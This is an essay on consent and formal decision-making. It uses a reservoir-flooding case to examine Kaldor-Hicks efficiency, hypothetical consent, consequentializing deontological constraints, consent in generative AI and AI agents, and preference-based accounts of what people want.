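A person can refuse something that would please her. Suppose a woman tells her brother not to repaint her kitchen, but he does it while she is away, and she loves it. He judged her taste correctly, but she can still complain that it was her kitchen and she had said no.

In 1979 a road accident in Ontario left Georgette Malette unconscious and badly injured. She carried a card stating that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood transfusion under any circumstances. Her doctor, David Shulman, knew about the card but gave her blood, and may well have saved her life. She sued him and won $20,000, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1990. A person could think that Shulman did her a great service but had no right to do it.

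People also agree to things that will not benefit or please them. A man who gives a kidney to a stranger accepts pain and some risk for no medical benefit to himself. He may dread the operation, but his consent is still valid, and a surgeon may act on it.

A procedure that maximised everyone's satisfaction could still violate people's consent, and one that never acted without consent could leave them miserable. Still, an adult's agreement is often good evidence that she expects to gain, and economists have relied on this when they judge trades. They have more difficulty judging changes that somebody has not agreed to.

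### Compensation that nobody pays

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A voluntary sale between two well-informed people usually qualifies if it affects no one else, but large public projects almost never do. If even one householder would be worse off with the reservoir at site A than at site B, building it at A is not a Pareto improvement over building it at B, however much the town saves.

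In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never do so. Kaldor thought that whether to compensate the losers was a political question, on which economists had no special authority.

The council can apply the test with figures it already has. At market prices, the households lose 12 million and the town saves 30 million. The town could compensate the households in full and keep 18 million, so flooding the valley passes. But the households have not agreed, and flooding the valley would pass even if the town never paid them.

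Paying the households would not by itself mean that they had consented. Suppose the council sends each household a cheque for the market price of 300,000 and floods the valley. Anyone who valued her home at more than that is still worse off. Even if the council paid enough to make every household better off by its own judgment, the council would have made a Pareto improvement against their will, as the brother did when he painted the kitchen.

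A serious argument for settling for compensation is that requiring every household's agreement gives each one a veto, so the last to sell can demand far more than its home is worth to it. Suppose 39 households accept 300,000 each, or 11.7 million in total. The fortieth could then ask for nearly 18.3 million, and the town would still gain slightly by paying. If several households try this, the deal may collapse even though there was a price at which all of them would gladly have moved. Many governments therefore allow compulsory purchase at roughly the market price. But a householder who will not sell at any price looks the same from outside as one who is bargaining, and compulsory purchase treats them alike.

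The test's result also depends on who owns what at the start, even if the households' attachment to their homes stays the same. If the valley belongs to the households, the relevant figure is the smallest sum they would accept to leave. At 1 million each, that is 40 million, and flooding fails the test. If the council already has the right to flood the valley, the relevant figure is the most the households would pay to stop it. If each could raise only 300,000, the total is 12 million, and flooding passes.

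The economists Glick and Lozada make this complaint more broadly, arguing that every economic definition of an efficiency improvement favours wealthy people or firms, either because it depends on the existing distribution of assets or because it gives large advantages to those with political influence or the means to sue quickly. The reservoir case supports the first part of their claim. If the valley contained 40 mansions worth 2 million each, flooding it would cost 80 million and fail the test. An analyst could make the valuation fairer by giving more weight to a poor household's losses than to a rich one's, but the households still would not have agreed to the flooding.

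### Did the losers agree in advance?

Defenders of the Kaldor-Hicks test sometimes say that applying it to every decision will make nearly everyone in a community better off in the long run, because people who lose from one project will gain from others. The American legal scholar and judge Richard Posner made a related argument about consent. He believed that judges should choose legal rules that maximise wealth, which he measured by what people are willing to pay for things, or would demand for giving them up. Critics said that this sacrifices the losers. In *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm*, Posner (1980) answered that the losers have often consented in advance.

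Posner begins with a lottery. Someone who buys a ticket and loses has consented to the loss, provided that nobody deceived or forced her. He extends this to business. An entrepreneur whose rival invents a better product loses money, but the profits people expect from running a business include a premium for that risk, so the entrepreneur has received compensation in advance. Similarly, if a factory leaves a town and house prices fall, the owners had already paid less for their houses because buyers knew that the factory might move.

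Posner's main legal example concerns road accidents. Under a rule of strict liability, a driver who injures someone pays whether or not he was careless. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he was careless, and people insure themselves against injuries from other accidents. Suppose everyone drives and faces the same risks. Under strict liability, each driver pays 100 a year for insurance. Under negligence, each pays 60 for insurance against claims and 30 for cover against his own injuries, a total of 90. Before anyone knows who will have an accident, every driver has reason to prefer the negligence rule. Posner concludes that a man who is later hurt by a careful driver, and receives nothing from him, has in a sense consented to the rule.

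Nobody asked the drivers whether they agreed, so Posner calls their consent implied rather than express. He compares this reasoning to that of a judge who fills a gap in a contract by asking what the parties would have agreed to if they had thought of the issue. Asking millions of people about every rule of accident law would be far too expensive, so he thinks we should ask what they would have said if bargaining had cost nothing.

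The legal philosopher Dworkin (1980) objected in *Why Efficiency?* that this confuses consent with self-interest. It may have been in a driver's interest to accept the negligence rule, but he did not accept it, and having an interest in making an agreement is not the same as making one. If the rule is fair because it gives everyone a better prospect, Posner can say so without claiming that anybody consented.

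Dworkin's point seems right, and the comparison with contracts makes it clearer. A judge who fills a gap in a contract has some reason to hold the parties to its spirit because they at least made a contract, whereas the drivers have made none for her to complete.

Jules Coleman, a philosopher of law writing in the same year, objected to the step from compensation to consent. A person can be fully compensated for an injury, before or after it happens, without having agreed to suffer it. Suppose a woman buys a flat cheaply because there are many burglaries on the street. The low price compensates her for the risk, but she has not given burglars permission to enter. The lottery is different because the buyer of a ticket knowingly takes part in an arrangement in which most people lose. The loss is hers to bear because she chose to play, and she would have made that choice even if the ticket had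 been a bad bargain.

The reservoir is a harder case for Posner than the road accidents. Some of the 40 families may have bought their homes at a discount after the council published its plans. Others inherited theirs from people who bought long before anyone thought of a dam. None of them faces the same prospects as a resident of the town, who will never lose a home to a reservoir. An argument based on what everyone could expect to gain works only if everyone was once in a similar position, and here that would have been before the families lived in the valley.

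Robin West, another legal scholar, questioned whether even real consent shows that people benefit. In a 1985 article, she compared Posner's picture of human beings with that of Franz Kafka, whose characters often agree to things because they wish to submit to authority, and suffer terribly as a result. Fiction can't show how common this motive is, but anyone who has signed something because an official seemed to expect it will recognise it. If the households gave in for that reason, the council could learn little about their welfare from their signatures.

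### What people would agree to

Like Posner, the philosopher John Rawls appealed to a hypothetical agreement. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or beliefs about how to live. He argued that they would protect basic liberties equally and allow inequalities only under strict conditions, including that the inequalities benefit the worst off.

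Dworkin had already criticised this kind of argument in 1973, when he wrote of Rawls's theory that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In one of his examples, he does not know the value of his painting on Monday and would have accepted $100 for it if somebody had offered. On Tuesday he discovers that it is worth much more. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. If he had actually sold it on Monday, the sale would have been a strong reason to hold him to the price, even though he had made a mistake.

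The usual reply is that hypothetical consent is meant to show whether terms are justified, whereas an actual agreement can bind people to terms that are not especially good, simply because they agreed to them. Rawls's veil of ignorance stops people from favouring themselves, so a principle they would choose from behind it is probably fair to everyone. Dworkin himself thought that Rawls's contract could be useful in this way, by helping to work out what a deeper commitment to treating people as equals involves.

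T. M. Scanlon made a similar use of agreement in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He held that an act is wrong if any set of principles allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. His method compares individuals' objections rather than adding them up. Suppose the town has 100,000 residents, who would each gain 300 from the saving of 30 million. A householder who objects to losing her home has a much stronger complaint than a resident who objects to losing 300, and on Scanlon's view the number of such residents doesn't change that. The Kaldor-Hicks test adds their gains together and reaches the opposite result.

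The veil of ignorance might favour the council. People who did not know where they would live could well accept a law that allowed compulsory purchase for essential projects, with generous payment, since any of them might need the water. They might also insist on an exception where another site would do for a modest extra cost. To work out which they would choose, one has to decide how badly people need secure homes and cheap water, so critics suspect that the imagined agreement adds nothing to the argument. If a principle is unreasonable because it imposes a terrible loss for a small gain, that already seems enough reason to reject it. Scanlon's defenders answer that we learn which reasons count by thinking about what others could reject, and that this rules out some reasons that would otherwise seem decisive, such as the sum of 100,000 small savings.

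Hypothetical consent does seem to give permission in some cases. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger after an accident because she would almost certainly agree if she could. But he relies on a guess only because he cannot ask her, and Malette's card shows that a known refusal defeats it. The council can ask the households and has done so. If the council argues that reasonable people in their position would agree to move, that may be a good reason for the households to change their minds, or for a law that would override them, but it does not mean that they have consented.

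### Consent to uses that nobody can list

Even a genuine agreement may cover much less than it appears to. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A company that wants to use personal data for several purposes must get consent for each one, and people may withdraw their consent at any time. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that generative AI, which produces new text, sound and images from what it has learned, makes these conditions very hard to meet.

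Pistilli and Trevelin call one difficulty with consent the scope problem. An actor records her voice for a system that will narrate audiobooks. The same system could later make her voice endorse a politician, give financial advice or deliver hate speech. She could not have considered every sentence it might produce, so they conclude that her consent cannot be properly informed.

This conclusion seems too strong for the actor. Someone who lends a friend her car does not know every road he will take, but she can still forbid him to race it. The actor agreed to audiobooks, so a company that uses her voice in a political advertisement is acting without her consent, and the remedy is to enforce the limit. The problem is worse when people agree to something as vague as "training AI models", which sets almost no limit to enforce. It is even worse when they cannot tell what their data will reveal.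 Pistilli and Trevelin cite the American retailer Target, which inferred that certain customers were pregnant from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. A teenager's father learned of her pregnancy after the company sent her advertisements for baby products. She presumably knew that the shop could see what she bought, but not that it could infer her pregnancy from it.

Withdrawing consent raises what Pistilli and Trevelin call the temporality problem. During training, one person's data may influence many of a model's numerical parameters, and deleting her file afterwards does not remove that influence. Retraining the model without her data is slow and expensive, and they doubt that it would remove every trace. One technique is to divide the training data into shards and train part of the system on each. If her data are in one of 100 equal shards, engineers need to retrain only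 about a hundredth of the system. But this becomes difficult at a large scale, and engineers still cannot recall recordings that the system has produced and other people have copied.

Surgery cannot be undone either, but nobody thinks this makes consent to it meaningless. The patient has the right to stop the operation before it goes further. The actor's position is worse because the company can keep using her voice after she has said no. For her withdrawal to mean anything, it must at least stop new uses of her voice, even if the model still contains some trace of it.

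Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which a person's free choice helps restrict her later choices. For example, people who share their financial records help build systems that may later refuse them credit. A mortgage also restricts later choices, but the borrower can read its terms before she signs.

People asked for consent may find it hard to choose freely. In 2019 the German competition authority ruled against Facebook for requiring users to let it collect data about them from other websites and apps. The authority reasoned that Facebook could impose such extensive tracking only because it dominated the market. Users had clicked to accept, but refusing meant giving up the main social network in the country.

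For these reasons, Pistilli and Trevelin want to move much of the burden from users to companies and regulators, with settings that protect privacy by default. They are also interested in Catherine Flick's account, which builds on the work of Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill and treats informed consent as waiving particular expectations rather than exercising autonomy. On this account, the actor starts with a right not to have her voice imitated, and waives it for audiobooks. She doesn't need to understand how the model works or foresee what it will say. But she does need to know which right she is giving up, so she cannot waive it if the company cannot tell her what it is.

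## Can a requirement of consent be put into a formula?

A council that wants its planning method to respect refusals has to decide how a refusal should affect the calculation. It could count a refusal as a cost, let a refusal rule a plan out, or compare plans by their refusals before comparing their costs.

### Penalty, constraint and absolute priority

One way to put consent into the formula is to subtract a penalty for each household that has not agreed. Flooding the valley leaves a surplus of 18 million after subtracting the households' losses at market prices. All 40 households refuse, so the council could subtract a further 0.5 million for each, or 20 million in total. The result would be −2 million, and the council would build at B.

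If the surplus rises to 28 million, perhaps because construction at A becomes cheaper, the result is +8 million. The council then floods the valley, although nobody there has changed their mind. Doubling the penalty only raises the threshold to 40 million. With any finite penalty, a large enough surplus therefore allows the council to override a refusal, even though the households never agreed to that threshold.

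A penalty also makes each household's protection depend on its neighbours. If five households agree to move, the total penalty falls to 17.5 million. The original surplus of 18 million now exceeds it, so the formula favours flooding the other 35. Someone who thinks that a desperate need for water can justify overriding refusals may still prefer a penalty, because a great enough need can outweigh it.

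A constraint works differently. Let *n*(*x*) be the number of households that the council would flood without their agreement by building at site *x*. The problem becomes:

minimise *c*(*x*), subject to *w*(*x*) ≥ *d* and *n*(*x*) = 0

No saving can make site A eligible now. But if every adequate site has at least one unwilling household, the method returns no site, and it treats a valley with one such household the same as a valley with 40. The council could write an exception into the constraint, such as "unless the town would otherwise run out of drinking water". According to Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, the philosopher Frances Kamm treats limits on rights this way. If it is permissible to kill someone only to save at least 50 lives, she would describe this as an absolute right not to be killed to save fewer than 50.

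Under absolute priority, the council chooses the site with the fewest unwilling households and considers cost only to break a tie. It would flood one unwilling household rather than two, no matter how much more that site cost.

| Encoding | Surplus of 18 million at A | Surplus of 28 million at A | Unwilling households at every site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.5 million each | Build at B | Build at A | Build wherever the score is best after penalties |
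| Constraint | Build at B | Build at B | No eligible site |
| Absolute priority | Build at B | Build at B | Build where the fewest households are unwilling |

### Why one utility function is not enough

The council might hope to express absolute priority as a single utility function with a large enough penalty. If it knows exactly what will happen, and counts whole households, it can. Let *s* be the surplus in millions, never below zero, and let the utility be:

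*u* = −*n* + *s* / (1 + *s*)

The fraction always stays below 1, so no surplus can make up for one more unwilling household.

The same function does not give consent absolute priority when the council is uncertain and uses it to calculate expected utility. Suppose one plan has a surplus of 28 million and a probability *p* of flooding one household that has not agreed. The alternative has no surplus and no such risk, so its utility is 0. The expected utility of the risky plan is 28/29 − *p*, or about 0.97 − *p*, so the council would choose it even if the chance of flooding the household were 90 per cent.

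Multiplying the penalty by a million changes the expected utility to 0.97 − 1,000,000*p*, but the council still accepts the plan if the risk is below about one in a million. Absolute priority requires the council to reject the plan however small the risk, so no real-valued utility function can give the right answer for every *p*. An infinite penalty is not a real number, and it would make a 1 per cent risk as bad as a 99 per cent risk.

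A real-valued function can fail even without uncertainty if the thing that has priority varies continuously. Suppose the council gives priority to minimising the area of land it floods without consent, and then prefers larger surpluses. The function would need a separate stretch of the number line for each possible area, so that a larger surplus could raise an option's score without lifting it above an option that floods less land without consent. Each stretch would contain a different fraction, but there are more possible areas than fractions, so no such function exists. The economist Gérard Debreu made this point in 1954.

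The ranking is still formal. A clerk could apply it by keeping two figures for each site and comparing the sites on one figure before the other.

### One violation that would prevent five

Robert Nozick thought that giving rights more weight in a calculation, even absolute weight, could misrepresent how they work. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a "utilitarianism of rights", which would minimise violations of rights instead of maximising happiness. He contrasted this with treating rights as side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations of rights.

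Absolute priority and a side constraint lead to different choices when one violation would prevent several. In a standard example, the Mafia will kill five innocent strangers unless you kill a sixth. Someone who minimises violations has to kill the sixth, but a side constraint forbids it. Similarly, suppose a neighbouring council will flood five households against their will unless this council floods one. If absolute priority counts violations by everyone, it requires this council to flood the household, whereas a side constraint requires the council to refuse, even though more people will lose their homes.

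If forcing people out of their homes is so wrong, it seems odd to refuse the act that would make it happen less often. Nozick appealed to Kant's idea that people are ends and not merely means, and to the fact that each person has a separate life. On this view, a benefit to five households does not make up for the loss to the sixth. But the five have separate lives too, and they could ask why the sixth should have more protection than they do.

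### Ranking outcomes from where one stands

Some philosophers try to remove the puzzle by consequentialising the constraint, which means restating it as an instruction to bring about the best outcome under a suitable ranking of outcomes. If a theory forbids breaking promises, for instance, they count a broken promise as a bad consequence. This requires a broad description of outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, an outcome now standardly covers everything that would be the case if the person acted, including the act itself.

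Amartya Sen has argued for descriptions of this kind. He distinguishes a "culmination outcome", which is only the final result, from a "comprehensive outcome", which includes how the result came about. One of his examples is a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it herself. The culmination outcome is the same either way, because she ends up in that chair, but she cares how she gets it.

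In the reservoir case, if the prices and new homes are the same, the culmination outcome is the same whether the residents all chose to sell or the council cleared the valley by force. The comprehensive outcomes differ, so a council that uses Sen's description can rank the voluntary sale higher without having to claim that consent matters only because it makes people happier or prevents lawsuits.

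A wider description does not solve the puzzle by itself, since five forced removals still seem worse than one. Nathan Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View*, sets out the difficulty using an earlier example. Hans, Franz and Jens can each kill someone, and each could prevent the other two from killing by doing so himself. If Hans must not kill, the outcome in which Franz and Jens kill has to be better than the one in which only Hans does. If Jens must not kill, the outcome in which Hans and Franz kill has to be better than the one in which only Jens does. Assume also that adding a killing always makes things worse. Reading ">" as "is better than", we get:

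Hans and Franz > Jens > Jens and Franz > Hans > Hans and Franz

The ranking goes round in a circle, so no consistent ranking can forbid all three men to kill.

The usual solution is to give each person a different ranking of outcomes. The encyclopedia's example is Abe, who could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. A bystander should prefer one broken promise to two. But Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his and the others break theirs. Many people already accept that rankings can differ like this, since a parent may reasonably care more about her own child's safety than a stranger's.

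On this account, the council should rank the outcome in which it floods one unwilling household below the outcome in which its neighbour floods five. The neighbour should rank them the other way round. An agent's ranking may also need to change over time. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz, 2020) describes a villain who has set a runaway trolley on course to kill five people and can now stop it only by pushing a sixth person to his death. Pushing him would reduce the number of murders the villain commits from five to one. A ranking that rules out the push must therefore place one murder he commits now below five he has already set in motion.

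### Brown's proof

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that consequentialists cannot restate every moral theory, even if they may describe and rank outcomes as they like. The proof depends on defining consequentialism as the view that there is one thing, the good, which everyone ought to maximise.

In his model, a person chooses from a finite list of possible worlds, and a moral theory determines which of them are permissible. A theory is consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of worlds always puts the permissible ones at the top. Brown shows that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

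- *Agent neutrality:* anyone who faces the same list has the same permissible options.
- *No moral dilemmas:* every list contains at least one permissible option.
- *Dominance:* if *x* is permissible and *y* is not on a list containing both, then *y* is not permissible on any other list containing *x*.

A theory with one ranking for everyone clearly must meet these conditions. To prove the converse, Brown constructs a ranking from the theory's verdicts on pairs of worlds. He counts *y* as at least as good as *x* if *y* is permissible when *x* is the only alternative. Since every list has a permissible option, this method can compare any two worlds.

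He then has to show that the comparisons are transitive. Suppose *y* is permissible against *x*, and *z* is permissible against *y*, but *z* is not permissible against *x*. On a list of all three, *z* is not permissible, because *x* rules it out. Nor is *y*, because if it were, dominance would make *z* impermissible against *y*, which contradicts the assumption. By the same reasoning, *x* is not permissible, because *y* would then be impermissible against *x*. Nothing on the list is then permissible, which contradicts the condition that there are no dilemmas.

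Nozick's view breaks agent neutrality. If two councils, North and South, each have to choose between a world in which only North violates a household's rights and a world in which only South does, each must choose the world in which the other is the violator.

A theory with absolute prohibitions can break the condition about dilemmas. Suppose it is always wrong to flood people's homes without their consent and always wrong to leave a town without water. If the council cannot avoid doing one or the other, every option is wrong.

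Dominance fails if people may settle for a good enough result. In one of Brown's examples, an option is permissible if it provides at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. When the options provide 120, 100 and 80 units, the minimum is 96, so the one with 80 is wrong and the one with 100 is permissible. If an option with 60 units replaces the one with 120, the minimum falls to 80, and the option with 80 becomes permissible even though the one with 100 is still available.

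These conditions also apply to the council's three encodings. Penalties and absolute priority each produce one ranking, so they meet all three conditions if every council counts all violations equally. The constraint fails the condition about dilemmas when no site is eligible. A theory that fails one of the conditions may still have an exact formal statement, for example in the more general format that Franz Dietrich and Christian List developed.

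Brown considers letting each person have a separate ranking, but thinks this amounts to saying that each person has a different thing to maximise. He regards his result as good news for consequentialism, since a theory that could absorb every rival would be empty. The result depends on his strict definition. Philosophers who accept separate rankings can still match Nozick's verdicts, though critics doubt that the resulting theory should be called consequentialism. People like the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, but it is less clear that they like the idea when "best" means best relative to the person acting.

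### Howard's first-person outcomes

Howard tries to keep a single kind of value and vary the outcomes. He starts from forms of consequentialism that judge an act by its expected outcome as it appears to the person choosing. His example is Lois Lane, who can make one call to save the world and does not know that Clark Kent is Superman. She values help from Superman at 10 and help from Clark at 1, and thinks each is 99% likely to answer his own phone. Calling Superman's number has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.91, and calling Clark's has only 1.09. The same man would come in either case, but he appears to her in two different ways, which affects what she should do.

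Howard thinks there is a similar difference between "I myself kill" and "Hans kills", even when Hans is the thinker. Only Hans can think the first thought about himself. Howard can therefore rank it among the worst outcomes without implying that Franz or Jens should kill to prevent it, because it is never one of their options. The circle disappears, and everyone can use the same ranking. Howard admits that it is odd for an outcome to become worse because of how it appears to someone. He replies that any moral theory with constraints must give special importance to the first person, since "do not kill" requires each of us to make sure that *I* do not kill.

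Howard also concedes that the special badness of "I myself kill" cannot be part of policy or public decision-making, because a policymaker sees other people's acts from the outside. He thinks the same is true of constraints generally. That seems too strong for rules, since a minister could forbid every council to flood unwilling households without claiming that each flooding is uniquely bad. But Howard is right that she could not get this result by adding up the badness of everyone's acts, because the total would favour flooding one household to save five.

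### Does the formula lose the reasons?

Even if a formula matches every verdict, it may give the wrong explanation. Schroeder points out that a consequentialist and a Kantian can agree that an act is right for different reasons, the consequentialist because it maximises the good and the Kantian because it respects people as ends in themselves. The problem is especially clear with absolute prohibitions, such as a complete ban on lying. A formula for that ban would require each person to treat her own lies as infinitely bad and other people's lies as much less bad, which few people who oppose lying believe. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, who build such models, accept this limitation. Schroeder quotes them as saying that their models of other theories "either misrepresent or make opaque such justifications".

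The philosopher Christopher Howard objects that consequentialising makes the reason about the wrong person. In the Mafia case, he thinks the sixth stranger's own value makes it wrong to kill them. If the explanation is that I ought to prefer an outcome in which I don't kill the stranger, the reason seems to be about me.

In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore offers a way to keep the stranger in the explanation of why the act is wrong. He holds that people are owed respect, that I should therefore prefer the outcome in which I do not use them merely as means, and that this preference makes it wrong to use them this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an explanation can have an intermediate step. The victim's value may therefore make an act wrong by way of a preference between outcomes.

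This answers the logical objection, but the intermediate step seems to add little. A householder's refusal already explains why the council may not flood her home, so the council does not need to compare two futures first. Muñoz would call her refusal a "responsive" reason, one that comes from the situation rather than from results. He argues that consequentialism is attractive only if the point of acting is to produce outcomes. A consequentialist who says that killing one person is worse than letting five die has to look beyond the effects of the act, since killing has the better effects, and this undermines the view of action that made consequentialism attractive in the first place.

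Even a council that only wants a method for choosing the right sites will need the reasons behind the verdicts when a new case comes up. For example, to decide whether an absent landlord's refusal counts as much as a resident's, it has to know why the residents' refusals mattered.

A single ranking can also hide differences between wrong acts. Schroeder gives the example of a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many people would say this is wrong even though it has a better result than leaving the children unvaccinated. In a ranking that places every violation below every permissible act, the vaccination may look no different from giving slightly too little to charity. Yet the doctor may owe the parents an apology or compensation, unlike someone who gave too little.

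Schroeder also thinks that formulas favour whatever is easiest to put into them. Health economists often compare treatments using the disability-adjusted life year, a measure of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Its simplest version ignores how health is distributed. When discussing how to construct the measure, Christopher Murray cited much evidence that people care about distribution, but he left it out because the evidence conflicted and the reasons were disputed. This was cautious, but it meant that anyone who wanted to include distribution had to argue against a default that nobody had needed to defend. A council that begins with costs and considers adding refusals later could easily make leaving out refusals the default in the same way.

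### Constraints under risk

The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentialises for a practical reason. It lets him apply decision theory to cases in which people don't know what will happen, where constraints are hard to apply. The main example in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) is a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, but nobody knows whether he intends to kill them. If he doesn't, shooting him may violate an absolute ban on killing the innocent.

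Someone who forbids any act with a chance of violating a constraint will forbid nearly everything, since even driving to work carries some chance of killing an innocent person. Under absolute priority, the council would have to choose the site with the smallest risk of a violation, even if the difference was one in a billion, so costs would hardly ever affect the choice.

A natural alternative is to forbid an act only when the probability of a violation is above some threshold, say 5 per cent. Suppose two acts each have an independent 4 per cent chance of violating the constraint. Each is permissible, but the chance that at least one violates it is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 per cent, so doing both is forbidden. This is not always strange, since a person may safely take either of two medicines but not both. It is more puzzling if each act would save ten lives and so is required, because the person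 then ought to do each act but ought not to do both.

This could easily happen to the council. Suppose all 40 households sign consent forms, and each form has an independent 4 per cent chance of being invalid because of forgery or hidden pressure. Each form passes the 5 per cent test, but the chance that at least one is invalid is 1 − 0.96⁴⁰, or about 80 per cent. To keep the risk for the whole project below 5 per cent, the council would need each form to be about 99.9 per cent reliable.

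Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, And Uncertainty*, reply by appealing to the individualism behind many constraints. If a constraint protects each person separately, there is no reason to add up risks to different people. A householder whose own form is 96 per cent reliable has no stronger complaint if the council also relies on her neighbours' forms. This reply fits Nozick's picture well and would let the council go ahead. But it would also let the council act when it was almost certain to wrong somebody, if the risk was spread across enough households. And if both 4 per cent risks fell on the same person, her own risk would be 7.84 per cent, so the original problem would return.

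A Kantian might reject the whole approach because, as Schroeder explains, Kantians may judge an act by the policy behind it and not by the probabilities of its outcomes. An act then either meets an obligation or does not, and there is no chance of a violation to calculate. A council that acts only after checking each form carefully would be acting on a good policy even if one signature later turned out to be forged. But the council would still have to decide how much checking is enough, and it is hard to see how it could do so without considering how likely mistakes are.

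Penalties are much easier to use under risk. If the penalty for each violation is 0.5 million, a 4 per cent chance of violation adds an expected penalty of 20,000 per household, or 800,000 for all 40. The total is the same whether the council treats the project as one act or many. However, the council gets this consistency by putting a price on violations again.

### What would a machine need to know about consent?

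All of these encodings assume that someone can tell who has consented. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) argues that AI researchers have neglected this question. Software often records that a user clicked "accept", but cannot represent what she accepted or reason about whether her consent was valid. Singh is concerned with agents, which are programs that act for a person or an organisation and whose decisions can affect other people. For example, if Alice's agent posts a photograph of her with her friends, it should make sure that the friends agree too.

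Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication. If it is only a state of mind, it is unclear how it can give permission to someone who doesn't know about it. If it is only communication, it is unclear what to say when someone signs by mistake. Singh wants to include both. He adapts Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication, which judges what people say by three standards, and sorts the conditions for valid consent accordingly:

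| Standard | What valid consent requires |
|---|---|
| Objective | The person communicates her consent and acts without coercion |
| Subjective | She is mentally fit, pays attention, intends to consent, and has true and complete beliefs about the matter |
| Practical | She meets legal conditions such as a minimum age, and the party asking neither dominates nor misleads her |

To use this account, an agent would need a model of its social setting, including the norms that determine whose consent an act requires. It would have to ask for consent clearly without exhausting people with questions, accept a refusal, and explain its decisions afterwards. It would also have to judge consent before acting, whereas courts usually do so after something has gone wrong. Singh borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Larry Alexander that applies to the forged signature. Someone who acts without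 real consent does wrong, but is culpable only if he does not believe he has it.

Singh presents these as problems for research and does not describe a working system. Some look manageable, since a program can check a date of birth or store a message. Others require the kind of judgment that a formula was supposed to replace. Singh asks whether consent is right when it comes from someone desperate, and that question would need an answer before a program could count the person's signature as consent.

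The council's formula has the same gap, because *n*(*x*) does not show how anyone counted the households. If three of the 40 sign forms without validly consenting, like the woman with dementia, *n*(A) is still 40, but a clerk who counted signatures would enter 37. With a penalty of 0.5 million per household and a surplus of 18 million, two more such signatures would lead the council to flood the valley.

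## Do preferences capture what a person wants?

A council that counted every refusal correctly would still not know what the households wanted, because a refusal does not show how a householder ranks the alternatives. Economists and decision theorists represent wants as preferences, which they can turn into numbers and use as *u* in the formula for expected utility. These numbers may or may not also measure a person's good, or what she values.

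### From rankings to numbers

Suppose a householder who may have to move can choose a flat in town, a cottage in the next valley or a caravan. Rational choice theory requires her preferences to be complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she likes *x* at least as much as *y*, and *y* at least as much as *z*, she likes *x* at least as much as *z*.

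With a finite list of options, these conditions guarantee that a utility function exists. Each option's score can be the number of options she likes less. If she prefers the flat to the cottage, by transitivity she prefers it to everything she likes less than the cottage. The flat's score counts all those options and the cottage too, so it is higher than the cottage's. If the caravan is the only other option and she likes it least, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Scores of 100, 7 and −3 would work as well, because only the order matters.

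Risk requires further axioms, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied in the 1940s. Continuity requires that some lottery between the flat and the caravan be exactly as good to her as the cottage. Independence requires that if she prefers the flat to the cottage, she also prefers a 10 per cent chance of the flat to a 10 per cent chance of the cottage when the other 90 per cent is the same in both lotteries. Anyone who meets all these conditions ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The relative sizes of the gaps between scores now matter too, which is why Bangkok had to score 3/4 in the earlier holiday example.

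The theorem shows that one can describe such a person as maximising something, but not that she calculates anything or that what she maximises is her own good. A miser and a saint could both satisfy the axioms. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept because it can mean a disposition to choose, a liking or an overall judgment. The householder might like the cottage more, judge that she ought to live near her mother in town, and choose the flat. The theorem holds for each of these rankings but gives them different utility functions.

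A utility function can also be too easy to find. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a person buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that values apples above oranges could explain this, but so could one that assigns a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. The second function fits her purchases perfectly but doesn't help predict what she will buy tomorrow.

### Mistakes and habits

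The woman who reached for petrol, believing it was gin, chose petrol but did not want to drink it. Choices made out of habit can also mislead an observer. If a householder has renewed the same insurance policy for twenty years without looking at any others, her renewals are poor evidence that she prefers it.

The usual reply is to count informed preferences, those a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. The economist John Harsanyi called these "true" preferences and distinguished them from "manifest" ones, which appear in behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest inferring true preferences from manifest ones by treating many apparent errors as a sensible use of limited time and attention, and by giving more weight to choices that people make after longer thought. On this approach, the householder's renewals show mainly that she had better uses for her time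 than comparing policies.

More information does not always improve a preference, however. Someone who watched hours of surgical film might refuse an operation she needs. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed an account that avoids this problem, in which a person's good is what a fully informed version of herself would want her actual self to want. The informed version might be squeamish about surgery and still want her actual self to choose the operation.

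David Sobel, who defended instrumental rationality against Raz, doubts that one adviser could know enough. To compare life in the valley with life in town, the adviser would have to know what it is like to live in each. But anyone who knows the town well may be unable to know part of what the valley is like for someone who has never left it.

Informed preferences still seem the right answer in simple cases such as the petrol example. But economists valued preferences partly because they could infer them from people's choices. With informed preferences, someone must also judge which facts are relevant and what the person would have chosen had they known them.

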